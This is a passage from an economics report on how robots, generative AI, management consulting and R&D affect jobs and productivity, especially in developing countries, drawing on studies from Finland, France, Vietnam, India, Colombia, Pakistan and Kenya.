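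This is plausible in the region because its export industries are less likely to run out of customers. The firms that adopt robots are also unusual. *How new technologies are reshaping work in East Asia and Pacific* (2025), a World Bank summary of the research, notes that new technologies are often worth buying only in sectors and countries with higher wages. A robot costs much the same everywhere, but the labour it saves is cheaper in a poor country. The factories that have bought robots so far may be those best placed to expand, and later adopters may do less well.

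Skilled workers gained most. Some people in routine and manual jobs moved into informal work, usually without a contract or social insurance. Output and trade grew faster in Vietnamese districts more exposed to robots, and neighbouring districts benefited too, but low-skilled workers in the exposed districts took informal jobs or moved away. Most of these people would still count as employed, so a government that made its support conditional on employment would need to specify formal jobs.

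### Generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, computer code and images on request, could affect jobs faster than factory robots do, and its effects could be harder to trace. A firm can start using it without buying a machine, and employees often start using it before their employer has decided whether to adopt it.

The most widely discussed evidence of job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The paper used data from ADP, which runs the payrolls of many American employers, to track employment up to mid-2025 in occupations with different levels of exposure to AI. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations did not suffer a similar fall. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people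 mainly use AI to automate tasks, and pay changed little.

The 13 percent estimate compares workers within the same firm, so troubled firms cutting all kinds of staff cannot alone explain it. It could still reflect a change that affected certain occupations for other reasons. Technology companies hired many young programmers during the pandemic, and higher interest rates then made hiring them less attractive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they excluded technology companies, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out.

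By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or working hours in Denmark. The study linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and teaching, to official data on pay and hours. By 2024 most employers in these occupations were encouraging chatbot use, yet the estimates rule out average effects larger than about 2 percent. Users reported saving around 3 percent of their working time, which is too little to change how many people a firm needs.

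The two results can both be true, because an average across all workers in an occupation can stay flat while fewer young people enter it, especially if firms respond by leaving vacancies unfilled. Job advertisements give this account some support. Liu, Wang and Yu examined American advertisements in *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a background paper for the World Bank's World Development Report 2026. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for the occupations most exposed to replacement by AI fell by an average of 12 percent relative to others, and the gap widened from 6 percent in the first year to 18 percent by the third. Advertisements for entry-level posts fell by more than the average. Advertisements are an imperfect measure of jobs, since firms can post several for one vacancy or none at all, but a single shock in 2022 is a less likely explanation for a gap that grows as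 the technology spreads.

All three studies cover AI from 2025 or earlier. The Danish workers used chatbots that answered questions and drafted text, whereas current systems can carry out long tasks with little supervision. The finding of no effect is therefore less likely to still hold than the finding of a fall in junior hiring, though neither shows how large the effect is now. None of the three studies compares firms that received public help to adopt AI with firms that did not, so there is still no equivalent of the Finnish study for AI.

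### What separated the gains from the losses

Firms' aims mattered somewhat in Finland. Only about 5 percent of subsidy applicants wanted to save labour without also changing what they made. Among firms with such aims, employment grew less and the workforce became somewhat more educated. The groups are small and the estimates imprecise, so they only tentatively suggest that a subsidy for a labour-saving project creates fewer jobs than one for a new product.

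How a firm competes may explain its intentions. Automating an assembly line requires a large upfront investment, which pays off only if the line makes the same product for a long time. One Finnish manufacturer told Hirvonen and colleagues that it could automate its assembly but would then have to commit to particular models, and it needed to keep changing them. The piston maker had a different reason to look for new products. It already supplied much of its small market, so cutting the price of an existing piston would not have won many more orders.

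Among 217 of the Finnish firms that were surveyed, the grants raised the average price of their products by about 30 percent, which suggests that the firms were selling something better. The French robot adopters that exported cut their prices. Both groups grew, but the French firms grew by making similar goods more cheaply, which more directly threatens rivals that make the same goods. A ministry could look for this difference by asking applicants what they will be able to sell that they cannot sell now, and who currently supplies those customers.

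In France, the jobs were lost at competitors of the firms that adopted robots, so requiring adopters to keep all their staff would not have prevented the losses. Adopters could have met that condition easily, since they were expanding anyway. National employment depends more on whether the industry can win customers abroad or sell more at home.

The type of technology also matters. The Finnish grants raised spending on machinery by €104,000 per firm but spending on software and other information technology by only €4,000, so they are a poor guide to subsidies for AI, which has more in common with software than with machine tools. Across Finnish manufacturing, industries that invested heavily in information technology went on to employ a larger share of graduates, while industries that invested heavily in machinery did not. These are correlations, and employing graduates may have led firms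 to buy software rather than the reverse. But they match earlier research on computers in other countries.

Some evidence suggests that firms can use AI to expand. Hirvonen and colleagues cite research by Tania Babina and co-authors in which firms that invested in AI grew mainly by introducing new products, much as the Finnish manufacturers did. These firms still have to decide who will do the additional work. The piston maker needed machinists for its new pistons because the robot arm could do only some of their tasks. A software company that uses AI to launch a second product may need additional experienced engineers to direct and check the work, while hiring fewer of the beginners who would once have written the code.

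## Why poor countries invest little in technology that seems to pay

Most of the firms in the previous section had already decided to invest. Many firms in poor countries never do, even though they could copy methods that richer countries have already paid to develop. In *The Innovation Paradox*, Cirera and Maloney (2017) try to explain why. They count an imported machine or a better way of running a workshop as innovation, so the paradox is mostly about adopting technology, not inventing it.

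According to Maloney's World Bank blog post *Why don't poor countries do R&D?*, middle-income countries often spend well under 0.5 percent of GDP on research and development (R&D), while advanced countries spend 3 percent or more. Poorer countries also spend less on licences for foreign technology, on equipment and on training.

Copper mining shows what a country can lose when its firms cannot adopt new technology. In 1860 Chile was the world's largest copper exporter and Japan the second largest, according to a Harvard presentation by Cirera and Maloney (2018), also called *The Innovation Paradox*. Chilean firms could not adopt advances in mining and metallurgy, and by 1900 they had sold their mines to foreigners. Japanese copper companies learned the new methods, and one of them, Sumitomo, later expanded into machinery, chemicals and banking. Cirera and Maloney conclude that a country unable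 to innovate in its present industries is unlikely to do better by moving into more fashionable ones. Chile and Japan differed in many other ways, so the comparison illustrates the argument more than it proves it.

### Returns that look too high

The belief that poor countries could earn exceptional returns on R&D owes much to *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D* (Griffith, Redding and van Reenen, 2004), a study of industries in twelve OECD countries. R&D produces new ideas, but it also helps a firm understand and copy ideas from elsewhere. A steelmaker whose engineers experiment with alloys, for example, will find it easier to work out how a rival made a better one. This second benefit should be greatest in poor countries, because they have the most left to copy.

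The estimates fit that idea. Cirera and Maloney report returns to R&D of 57 percent in the United States, 77 percent in the United Kingdom and 88 percent in Italy, the furthest of the three from the frontier. A return of 57 percent means that an extra $100 of R&D raises output by $57 a year.

The return rises by about 56 percentage points per unit of distance on the scale used in the Harvard presentation. Extending this straight line gives returns of about 120 percent for South Korea, 175 percent for Malaysia and 190 percent for Argentina. For poorer countries, Cirera and Maloney extrapolate a return of 200 to 300 percent.

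Those figures are hard to believe. At a return of 200 percent, a country that spent 1 percent of GDP on R&D every year would add two percentage points to its growth rate, and one that spent 3 percent would add six. Either poor countries are missing an extraordinary opportunity, or the relationship changes beyond the range of countries that Griffith and colleagues studied.

### The inverted U

To find out whether it bends, Goni Pacchioni and Maloney (2017), in *Why don't poor countries do R&D?*, used data from rich and poor countries, averaged over five-year periods between 1960 and 2010. They started from a production function in which output (Y) depends on knowledge, physical capital and labour. If a country's R&D spending (R) adds to its stock of knowledge, the growth of output is approximately

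growth of Y = r × (R/Y) + contributions of capital and labour

where r is the return to R&D. Most studies estimate one value of r for every country. Goni Pacchioni and Maloney let r change gradually with a country's distance to the frontier, and let the contributions of capital and labour change too. This is roughly like running a separate estimate for each group of countries at a similar level of development.

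Expected growth can raise R&D, so Goni Pacchioni and Maloney used two instruments, variables that affect R&D but have no other connection to growth. One was a country's R&D in earlier years, which current events cannot have caused. The other was the strength of its intellectual property laws, which often reflect trade agreements with rich countries more than local business prospects.

Neither instrument is perfect. R&D changes slowly, so earlier spending may reflect the same optimism as current spending. A trade agreement that tightens patent law may also open export markets, which could raise growth without any research. Still, the main result held with and without the instruments.

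Returns to R&D rose with a country's distance from the technological frontier, as Griffith and colleagues had found, but only up to a point. Beyond that point they fell, and may have been negative in the poorest countries. According to Cirera and Maloney's column for VoxEU, the contributions of physical capital and education-adjusted labour stayed roughly constant across levels of development, so the pattern is specific to R&D.

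Sources differ somewhat on where the peak lies. The column places it at about the income of modern Argentina, the 2017 book at that of Argentina or Chile, and Maloney's blog post at that of Mexico, Hungary or Malaysia. All of these countries have incomes well above those of the poorest countries, so the curve's overall shape is the same whichever estimate is right. But a government in a middle-income country could not use the curve to tell which side of the peak it is on.

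Cirera and Maloney's book contains a simple equation that helps explain the shape. A firm's gain in knowledge is

λ × R × (1 − A/A*)

where A is the knowledge it has, A* is the knowledge available at the frontier, and λ (lambda) measures how efficiently it turns spending into usable knowledge. A firm with 80 percent of frontier knowledge has a gap of 0.2, and one with 20 percent has a gap of 0.8. If the two are equally efficient, the same spending brings the second firm four times as much. But if the second firm is only an eighth as efficient, because it has few engineers and poor managers, the spending brings it half as much. Returns rise with distance as long as the gap widens faster than efficiency falls.

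This equation cannot produce a negative return. For the return to be negative, R&D has to take money or people away from something more useful. A country with few engineers might lose output if it moved them from maintaining power lines to a research institute.

Some countries have spent heavily on R&D despite low expected returns. In an earlier version of the research, Goni and Maloney (2014) suggest that China and India could justify their rapid increases in R&D spending because multinational companies, which did most of the patentable research there, brought the missing skills and organisation. If so, a country does not have to develop everything it lacks on its own.

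### Investments that pay only together

Cirera and Maloney attribute the falling returns to a shortage of complementary investments. Such a shortage can make a good technology look bad. In a hypothetical example, a workshop can buy a new technology, train its staff, do both or do neither. Each investment costs 5.

| Investment | Output | Gain | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
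| Technology only | 102 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Training only | 104 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Both | 115 | 15 | 10 | +5 |

Neither investment pays by itself, but the two pay together. Technology adds 2 to output if the staff are untrained and 11 if they are trained. In general, if F(1,0) is output with technology alone, F(0,1) with training alone, F(1,1) with both and F(0,0) with neither, the two are complements when

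F(1,1) − F(0,1) > F(1,0) − F(0,0)

Here 11 is greater than 2, so the condition holds. Of the total gain of 15, 6 comes from the separate effects and 9 from the combination.

Now suppose the government pays 4 of the 5 that the technology costs. If nobody nearby can train the staff, the workshop still buys it, because the workshop pays only 1 and gains 2. The country as a whole has spent 5 to gain 2. Evaluators of the programme might conclude that the technology is useless, although it would have added 11 in a country with trained workers.

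The subsidy would add little if training were easy to get, because a workshop that understood its options would buy both the technology and the training without help. The subsidy is most useful to a workshop that has 5 in cash and cannot borrow, because if the state pays for most of the technology, the owner can afford the training too. Requiring recipients to train their staff could also help, but only where the owner had overlooked training. Where there are no trainers, the requirement would stop the workshop from applying.

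For the same reason, low R&D spending does not by itself show that a country should spend more on R&D. Cirera and Maloney argue that Nepal would waste enormous resources if it tried to match South Korea's R&D share of GDP, because Nepalese firms lack the equipment and skilled people to use that much new knowledge. Yet governments often set targets as if low R&D were itself the problem. The European Union once aimed to raise R&D from 1.9 to 3 percent of GDP by 2010, partly to catch up with the United States and Japan, and a Chilean president proposed 1.5 percent by the same year.

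They also simulate how much each country should invest in knowledge, given its physical and human capital. South Korea's R&D, though high, looks too low by this standard, while Colombia, Senegal and Tunisia invest more than expected. Across countries, the shortfall is almost unrelated to R&D as a share of GDP. The simulation treats differences in total factor productivity as differences in innovation, although some of them arise because capital and workers are in the wrong firms, so its results for any one country are shaky. They are more persuasive as evidence against ranking countries by R&D alone.

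### Other explanations

Weak finance and weak competition are among the other plausible explanations for low investment. If firms had excellent projects but could not borrow, the few that found the money should earn very high returns. The same should be true if firms neglected good projects because they faced little competition. R&D in the poorest countries does not appear to earn such returns, which counts against either being a complete explanation.

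Limited access to finance and weak competition can still help explain why firms invest so little. A firm that pays for research but cannot get a loan for the machine it needs next will earn little from the research. Protection from competition can let badly managed firms survive and give the others less reason to improve. Cirera and Maloney therefore treat problems with finance and competition as causes of the shortage of complements, not as alternative explanations for low investment.

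That makes their theory hard to refute, since almost any weakness in an economy can count as a missing complement. The inverted U shows that returns fall in poor countries, but not which shortage is responsible. A government needs to know this to choose between schools, banks and management advice.

Lehto, Böckerman and Huovari (2011) found that Finnish plants gained less from their own R&D the further they lagged behind the leaders in their industry, whereas the simple catch-up story predicts that they would gain more. Finnish plants share the same laws and national school system, so something inside the lagging plants, such as management or technical skill, probably explains part of the difference.

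Firms may also be unaware of their own weaknesses. Managers tend to overrate their abilities, and Cirera and Maloney write that firms "do not know what they do not know". Experiments in which consultants improved factory management (covered in the next section) suggest that some firms were missing profitable changes. This finding is hard to reconcile with the claim in the World Bank's *Low Innovation is a Critical Barrier to Developing-Country Growth* (2017), a press release for their book, that low adoption is a "rational response" to the constraints firms face.

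The two ideas are compatible if they apply to different decisions. The owner of the workshop in the table is right to reject the technology if the staff stay untrained. The owner's mistake is to overlook that training could make it worthwhile. On this reading, a subsidy for technology addresses the wrong problem, and advice might help more than money.

Another possibility is that firms invest too little because others can copy them for free. Cirera and Maloney cite estimates that R&D in the United States returns 55 to 58 percent to society but only 14 to 21 percent to the firm that pays for it. *Private Return to R&D Activities in Chile* raises a similar question about Chile, where the social return is close to 60 percent but companies fund only 35 percent of R&D. Copying also happens in rich countries, so it can explain why poor countries invest less only if they protect ideas less well.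 Some evidence suggests that they do. Cirera and Maloney cite research in which the security of intellectual property, the quality of research institutions and those institutions' links with business together account for about half of the gap in how productively countries turn R&D into patents.

Low wages make robots less profitable in poor countries, but low wages do not explain why firms pass up better designs, quality control or other improvements that do more than save labour.

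The most serious doubt is whether R&D is a good measure of adoption. Maloney told an IMF (2018) podcast that the task for poor countries is "not about inventing new things" but about finding, adapting and using ideas that already exist. A garment factory can do much of that by buying a cutting machine and learning from the supplier, and none of this may be recorded as R&D. The inverted U could therefore mean that formal research pays badly in poor countries while simple adoption still pays well.

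Cirera and Maloney have two partial answers. Poor countries invest less in every kind of innovation the two researchers measure, so their investment is low even if R&D is a poor measure of it. The researchers also used company surveys to estimate how much more productive firms were after introducing any new product or process. The statistically significant effects were often large, but not obviously larger in poorer countries.

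The survey estimates are weak, though. Better firms are more likely to innovate, which probably inflates the figures, and the comparison leaves out countries without a significant result. The case for low returns to R&D in the poorest countries is reasonably good, but it is much less certain that returns to adoption are low in general, and they probably vary a lot between technologies.

### The innovation policy dilemma

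A government has more to fix when many complements are missing, but governments in poor countries usually have fewer skilled officials and less effective agencies to do the work. Cirera and Maloney call this the innovation policy dilemma. Sweden's innovation ministry can concentrate on research because Swedish banks, schools and courts already work. In a low-income country, a ministry's research grants may fail because of problems that the ministries of education, trade and finance are responsible for.

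State capacity, a government's ability to design, monitor and enforce its policies, can fail in several ways. Officials may copy a foreign institution that solves a problem their country does not have. Ministries may run uncoordinated programmes whose budgets bear little relation to their stated goals. A new government may cancel a programme that needed twenty years to work. Firms that expect this will be reluctant to make long-term investments, even with a generous subsidy.

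Cirera and Maloney's proposed way out is to attempt less at once and to match support to what firms can already do. They describe three stages, which they call the capabilities escalator:

1. Firms learn to manage production well, with help from business advisers and training in basic management.
2. They learn to find, adopt and adapt existing technology, with help from technology centres and specialists who visit firms.
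3. They learn to invent, with support for R&D and closer links to universities.

The order of the stages is only a guide to priorities, because even poor countries have some advanced firms. Good universities also take decades to build, so a government has to start on the third stage early. But it should not expect research spending to make up for firms' inability to plan production. Italy, Japan, Singapore and the United States are rich but still work on the first stage by paying for advice on basic management. Most developing countries' growth strategies include no such policy.

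The escalator is a sensible way to set priorities, but Cirera and Maloney offer it as a rule of thumb, and the evidence for individual programmes is stronger than for the sequence. It also depends on firms' own abilities being the shortage to tackle first. A well-managed factory that has electricity for only six hours a day will not gain much from another management course. Advice also requires a competent state, because someone has to choose the advisers and recognise when they are ineffective.

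### Does AI change the paradox?

Using AI seems to require fewer complementary investments than running a steel mill. A shopkeeper with a phone can use a chatbot without importing a machine or hiring an engineer. In the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), its chief economist, Indermit Gill, argues that developing countries can benefit from small, cheap AI tools without large models or data centres of their own. Gill also thinks they must hurry, because AI is spreading faster than electricity or the internet did.

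In a background paper for the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, Cirera, Diego Comin, Marcio Cruz and Kyungmin Lee draw lessons about AI from other advanced digital technologies. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers older technologies as well. It finds that the delay before countries adopt a new technology fell from 50 years for those invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. But developing economies still use technologies only 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. This gap in use widened for older technologies but has begun to narrow for those that appeared after 2000. The narrowing is the paper's best evidence that digital technology could be different.

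Figures for AI adoption depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. In a June 2025 survey described in the World Bank's *How AI travels*, around 40 percent of more than 2,200 companies in emerging markets reported some use of AI. All of them had backing from professional investors, so they are far from typical. A newer World Bank survey found that about a fifth of small formal firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand used AI chatbots, as Southeast Asia Connect reports. None of these is among the poorest countries. In low-income countries, generative AI had barely started to spread by early 2026, according to NL4WorldBank's *From predictions to practice* (2026).

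So access remains part of the problem in the poorest places, where many people lack reliable power or an affordable connection. Elsewhere the problem is shifting from access to effective use. In the workshop example, suppose the technology is an AI tool whose cost falls from 5 to 1. The tool adds 2 to output even without training, so it now pays for itself and nearly every workshop adopts it. But output reaches only 102, when it would reach 115 if the workshops also trained their staff. Counting users would make the paradox appear to be gone, even though most of the potential gain was still missing.

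The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* warns that importing AI tools is not enough and that countries must adapt them to local languages and institutions. Warren, Gonzalez Canosa and colleagues put more weight on the firm, arguing that technology creates capacity but the gains depend on how the firm reorganises. *Exploring the Drivers and Performance Impacts of Advanced Digital Technologies* notes in its discussion of Latin America that firms tend to adopt advanced digital tools after simpler ones. A business that keeps its accounts on paper has little data for an AI system to analyse.

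The main counterargument is that some technologies let countries skip a stage. IFC's *Accelerating AI Investment in Emerging Markets* cites mobile money and off-grid solar power as examples, but cautions that such leaps are neither automatic nor guaranteed. Both succeeded partly because they removed the need for a missing complement, which was a bank branch for mobile money and a grid connection for solar power.

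AI might supply some of the missing training and management expertise. A chatbot could teach the workshop's staff to use a new machine, or show its owner how to cost an order. This would weaken the paradox, and it becomes more likely as AI improves. The owner would still have to recognise good advice, find the money and persuade the staff to work differently.

Slow progress on these complements could also be bad for jobs. According to Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides*, a joint paper by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank finds that disruption from generative AI may reach developing economies before the productivity gains do, because their digital infrastructure is weaker and their work is organised differently. In the meantime, much of the AI that firms adopt could be so-so automation.

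## Investments inside the firm: management, training and reorganisation

A firm controls some of the complements that make technology worthwhile. It can rearrange the work, train its staff, change how it pays them, keep better records and improve its management. These changes can take far longer than buying the technology.

Electricity is the standard historical example. The economic historian Paul David showed that the electric dynamo, which appeared in the 1880s, did not measurably raise aggregate productivity until the 1920s, as Hazan (2026) recounts in *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?*. Steam-powered factories had several storeys, with shafts carrying power to the machines. Electric motors let manufacturers put the machines on a single floor, in whatever order suited the work, but only after rebuilding the factory.

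Firms also need to reorganise and have data to use AI. According to the World Bank's *Making AI work*, most multinational companies introduce AI only in subsidiaries that already use related systems, such as cloud computing or software that links accounts, stock and orders.

### Better management in Indian textile mills

Records are of little use unless someone acts on them. Among weaving plants near Mumbai that were about to receive free advice in 2008, 93 percent recorded defects in their cloth. Only 29 percent checked the defects daily or by type, and none had a standard way of acting on what they found.

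The advice was part of a randomised experiment, which Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) describe in *Do Management Interventions Last?*. It covered 28 plants in 17 family-owned firms with about 270 employees each. Consultants spent a month assessing each plant and recommended changes from a list of 38 practices that are normal in American, European and Japanese factories. A randomly chosen group of firms then got four more months of help making the changes. Use of the practices rose by 38 percentage points in the plants with extra help and by 12 points in the others.

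Output at the firms with extra help rose by 9.4 percent relative to the others, because the mills scrapped less cloth and their looms broke down less often. Total factor productivity rose more, by 16.6 percent, because the mills also held less stock and spent fewer hours mending faulty cloth. The two figures imply that the mills used about 6 percent fewer inputs.

The 2013 journal article on the experiment rounds the productivity gain to 17 percent. Some later summaries give 11 percent, including a presentation by Cirera and Maloney that cites the article. The lower figure appears in an earlier working paper, *Does Management Matter?* by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues.

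The extra profit came to about $325,000 a year per plant. The consultancy charged the researchers $75,000 per firm and put the market price at up to $250,000, so the advice would have paid for itself within a year even at that price. Yet none of the firms had bought it. Many directors were sceptical at first, and the consultants often had to start with an easy change in one part of the factory and extend it once it worked. In later years the firms that had received the extra help hired more consultants at their own expense. This supports the idea that owners overlook profitable changes until they have seen one.

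When Bloom and colleagues returned in 2017, the plants with extra help had lost 40 percent of their improvement in management, but they were still about 20 percentage points ahead of the comparison plants. These plants most often dropped a practice because a new plant manager had arrived. Across all the plants, directors' lack of time was another common reason. The practices had spread to other plants in the same firm but rarely to competitors, so a government that wanted to improve a whole industry could not rely on firms to copy their competitors.

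In the follow-up, the firms with extra help had an estimated 16 percent more looms and 23 percent fewer employees than the comparison firms by 2017. Looms per employee were therefore 51 percent higher (1.16 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 1.51). With only 17 firms, the changes in looms and employees could each have arisen by chance, though the change in the ratio is statistically significant. The fall in employment is plausible, because better cloth needs fewer menders and a weaver can look after more looms if they rarely stop. Better management can displace workers much as a machine can. The menders still lose their jobs, even if few governments would want to preserve work that exists only because the looms produce faulty cloth.

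### Group consulting in Colombia

The Indian consulting was too expensive for most small firms and most governments. *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting* (Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie, 2020) reports a trial of cheaper versions in Colombia, with 159 makers of car parts that had an average of 59 employees. The trial randomly divided the firms into three equal groups, and all received an assessment. One group then received 500 hours of individual consulting from local specialists, at about $29,000 per firm. Another received 408 hours of consulting in small groups of neighbouring firms, at about $10,500 per firm. The state paid, but the firms had to commit staff time.

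The firms needed the help more than they realised. On a five-point scale of management quality, Colombian manufacturers scored 2.50 on average but rated themselves at 3.76. American firms scored 3.32 and rated themselves at 3.57.

Group and individual consulting improved management by about the same amount, 8 to 10 percentage points on a list of 141 practices. Over the next three to four years, group consulting added 6 to 15 workers per firm and raised sales by about 30 percent, while the estimates for individual consulting were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. Group consulting also appeared to raise labour productivity by 11 to 14 percent, but Iacovone and colleagues call that gain significant in their abstract and not in their introduction, so it is best treated as uncertain.

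The Colombian programme cost $10,500 per firm, or $700 to $1,750 for each of the 6 to 15 additional workers. The Finnish machinery grants cost about €40,000 per additional job. The gap is too large to be due to lower wages in Colombia alone. Neither figure is net of jobs that competitors may have lost.

Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney (2026), in *Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade*, used official records to follow the firms until 2024 and found that the gains lasted. By then, 75 percent of the comparison firms had survived, and the survival rate was 13 percentage points higher with group consulting. The difference was largest among firms that had been badly managed at the start, where 92 percent survived with group consulting, compared with 56 percent without any. Annual sales were 55 percent higher with group consulting, and profits were 48 percent higher. Surviving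 firms employed an estimated 28 percent more people, though this estimate is imprecise, and were more likely to export.

It is less certain that working in groups was the reason. Individual consulting had about half as large a long-run effect on sales and profits as group consulting, but with so few firms the difference could be due to chance. The difference in survival is less likely to be due to chance. Some evidence also suggests that the firms learned from each other. They tended to improve the same practices as others in their group, even when no member had been good at them beforehand, and a year later 54 percent still talked to other members occasionally.

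The Colombian firms hired more workers as their management improved, whereas the Indian mills, if anything, reduced their workforces. Differences in their markets may explain part of this. Imports made up 68 percent of sales in the Colombian industry at the start, and many of the firms already exported, so a better-run firm could win customers from many foreign rivals. The Indian mills sold mainly at home, and much of their gain came from needing less labour per metre of cloth. This explanation fits the French evidence on import competition, but neither experiment tested it.

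Consulting can also fail. Iacovone and colleagues note that another Colombian programme, which aimed to raise exports and productivity, had no effect or a negative one.

### The retracted Italian study

*The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) once seemed to show that management training and advanced machines each make the other more effective. It compared Italian firms that took part in a post-war American aid programme with firms that missed out because of an unexpected budget cut. Some participating firms had sent managers to train in the United States, and others had received machines. The article reported that the training improved performance for at least fifteen years, while the benefit of the machines levelled off.

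The *American Economic Review* has retracted the article, so it cannot count as evidence here. Cirera and Maloney had cited it alongside the Indian experiment as proof that such programmes work, and Bloom and colleagues had noted that its long-run productivity gain was close to their own. The Indian and Colombian results do not depend on it. However, both experiments provided advice without machines, so they cannot show whether subsidised equipment yields higher returns in a well-managed factory.

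### Footballs and piece rates in Pakistan

Firms can also fail to adopt a technology because the people who would use it lose money by doing so. Firms in Sialkot, Pakistan, make about 40 percent of the world's footballs. The usual design has 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather by pressing down on a metal die. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2014) invented a die that fits more pentagons onto each sheet. It cuts the cost of material for the pentagons by at least 6 percent and total costs by about 1 percent. Profit margins in the industry average 8 percent, so if prices stayed the same, that saving would raise a typical firm's profit by more than a tenth.

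In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, its value in cash ($300) to 18 others, and nothing to another 79. They expected most of the 35 to use it quickly and planned to study how it spread to the other firms. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

The die itself worked. One of the largest firms in the city, which had received nothing, bought a total of 32 on nine occasions. When Atkin and colleagues asked the other firms why they had not adopted it, the most common answer was that their cutters refused to use it.

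More than 90 percent of the firms paid their cutters purely by the piece. The new die slowed cutters down, at least at first, so one who worked 10 percent slower while learning would have earned 10 percent less, while the owner kept all the savings on material. Printers, who had to adjust their work slightly, had a weaker version of the same problem. Some workers told owners that the die was no good, and the owners, who did not cut panels themselves, tended to believe them. The large firm that bought 32 dies paid a monthly salary with a performance bonus, so its cutters had much less to lose.

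In September 2013 the researchers tested this explanation on the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. They reminded all of them of its benefits and offered another demonstration. At half the firms, they also explained the conflict over pay to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner within a month that they could use the die well. Each half contained 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Five of them adopted it in the half where workers were offered payment, and none did in the other half.

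The payments totalled $270 per firm, which the median firm would recover in less than three weeks. Atkin and colleagues could not tell whether the owners had failed to offer something similar because they had not thought of it or because they expected a change in the pay system to cause more trouble than an unproven die was worth. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of explaining the problem to the owner. The difference was statistically significant despite the small number of firms, and Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their 2017 article.

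The experiment measured adoption, not employment. The die saves leather rather than labour, so there is little reason to expect it to displace anyone. Workers still resisted it because it threatened their pay. They would have a stronger reason to resist a technology that also threatened their jobs, and few people would help automate their own jobs in return for a month's earnings.

This may matter for AI. A clerk who finds that a chatbot can write in an hour a report that used to take a day has some reason to keep quiet if the manager is likely to cut the team. The World Bank reports that veteran employees at a Colombian bank resisted AI tools, but it does not give their reasons. A firm that shared the gains, or promised to retrain people whose work shrank, might learn more about what its technology can do. A promise to protect workers could then raise productivity as well as limit job losses,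 but the football experiment tested only a small one-off payment.

### Skill and judgement in using AI

AI can be both the new technology and the training. In the customer-support study that found an average gain of about 15 percent, the newest and least skilled staff improved by 35 percent and the most experienced hardly at all. The tool appears to have passed on what the best agents knew. Firms have been advertising fewer junior posts in occupations exposed to AI, even though this effect might make beginners more attractive to hire. The gain for beginners may be smaller than the saving from letting AI do the work.

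Business owners face more open-ended problems, and AI advice has not helped them all equally. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that gave randomly chosen Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser through WhatsApp. The trial found no clear effect on average, but entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15 percent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse.

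The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. A support agent gets a suggested reply to a particular customer and soon learns whether it worked, whereas a shopkeeper who asks how to increase sales may get ten sensible suggestions and has to know which of them suits the shop. This seriously weakens the hope that AI can replace missing management skills in poor countries, since the people who most need the skills gained least. Current AI is much better than the GPT-4 system in the trial, and an AI adviser that asked for the shop's accounts and followed up on its suggestions might do better. The trial measured revenue and profit, not employment.

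Experienced professionals can also misjudge AI. Hazan describes an experiment with 758 management consultants in which those with GPT-4 worked 25 percent faster on tasks the system could do well. On a task beyond its abilities, they were 19 percent less likely to reach the right answer than colleagues without it. A related study of 244 consultants found that some gave AI selected tasks and deepened their own expertise, while others handed over entire assignments and learned nothing. The consultants chose how to work, so those who learned more may have been more interested in learning. Still, the study suggests that training should cover when to rely on AI as well as how to operate it. Both studies examined people's work and skills, and they do not show how many people the employers needed afterwards.

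### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation takes time and money before it produces anything a firm can sell. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that this makes a major new technology look worse than it is at first, and better than it is later. In Hazan's summary of their argument, firms spend heavily on new processes, training and data, which are intangible investments because they are not physical assets like machines or buildings. Conventional statistics count this spending as a cost but do not count most of what it creates as output, so measured productivity dips and then rises in a J shape.

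A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. It adopts AI and assigns ten workers to redesign the work for a year.

| Period | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Output sold | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| During | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| After | 100 | 0 | 108 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

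Measured productivity falls by 10 percent during the redesign because the ten workers' work on it is not counted as output. If the redesign is worth the ten units of output given up to produce it, actual productivity did not fall. Afterwards, the statistics overstate productivity growth. Part of the 8 percent gain is a return on the redesign, as it would be if the firm had bought a machine, but because nobody recorded the redesign as capital, the whole gain is counted as growth in total factor productivity.

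For the whole economy, leaving out some small adjustments,

growth of measured total factor productivity ≈ true growth + c × growth of intangible capital − s × growth of intangible investment

where c measures how much output depends on unrecorded intangible capital and s is the share of output that firms invest in it. Suppose both are 5 percent. In the early years investment grows by 40 percent a year and the stock of capital by 10 percent, so measured growth is 1.5 percentage points too low (0.5 − 2.0). Later investment stops growing, but the stock still grows by 20 percent a year, and measured growth is 1 point too high.

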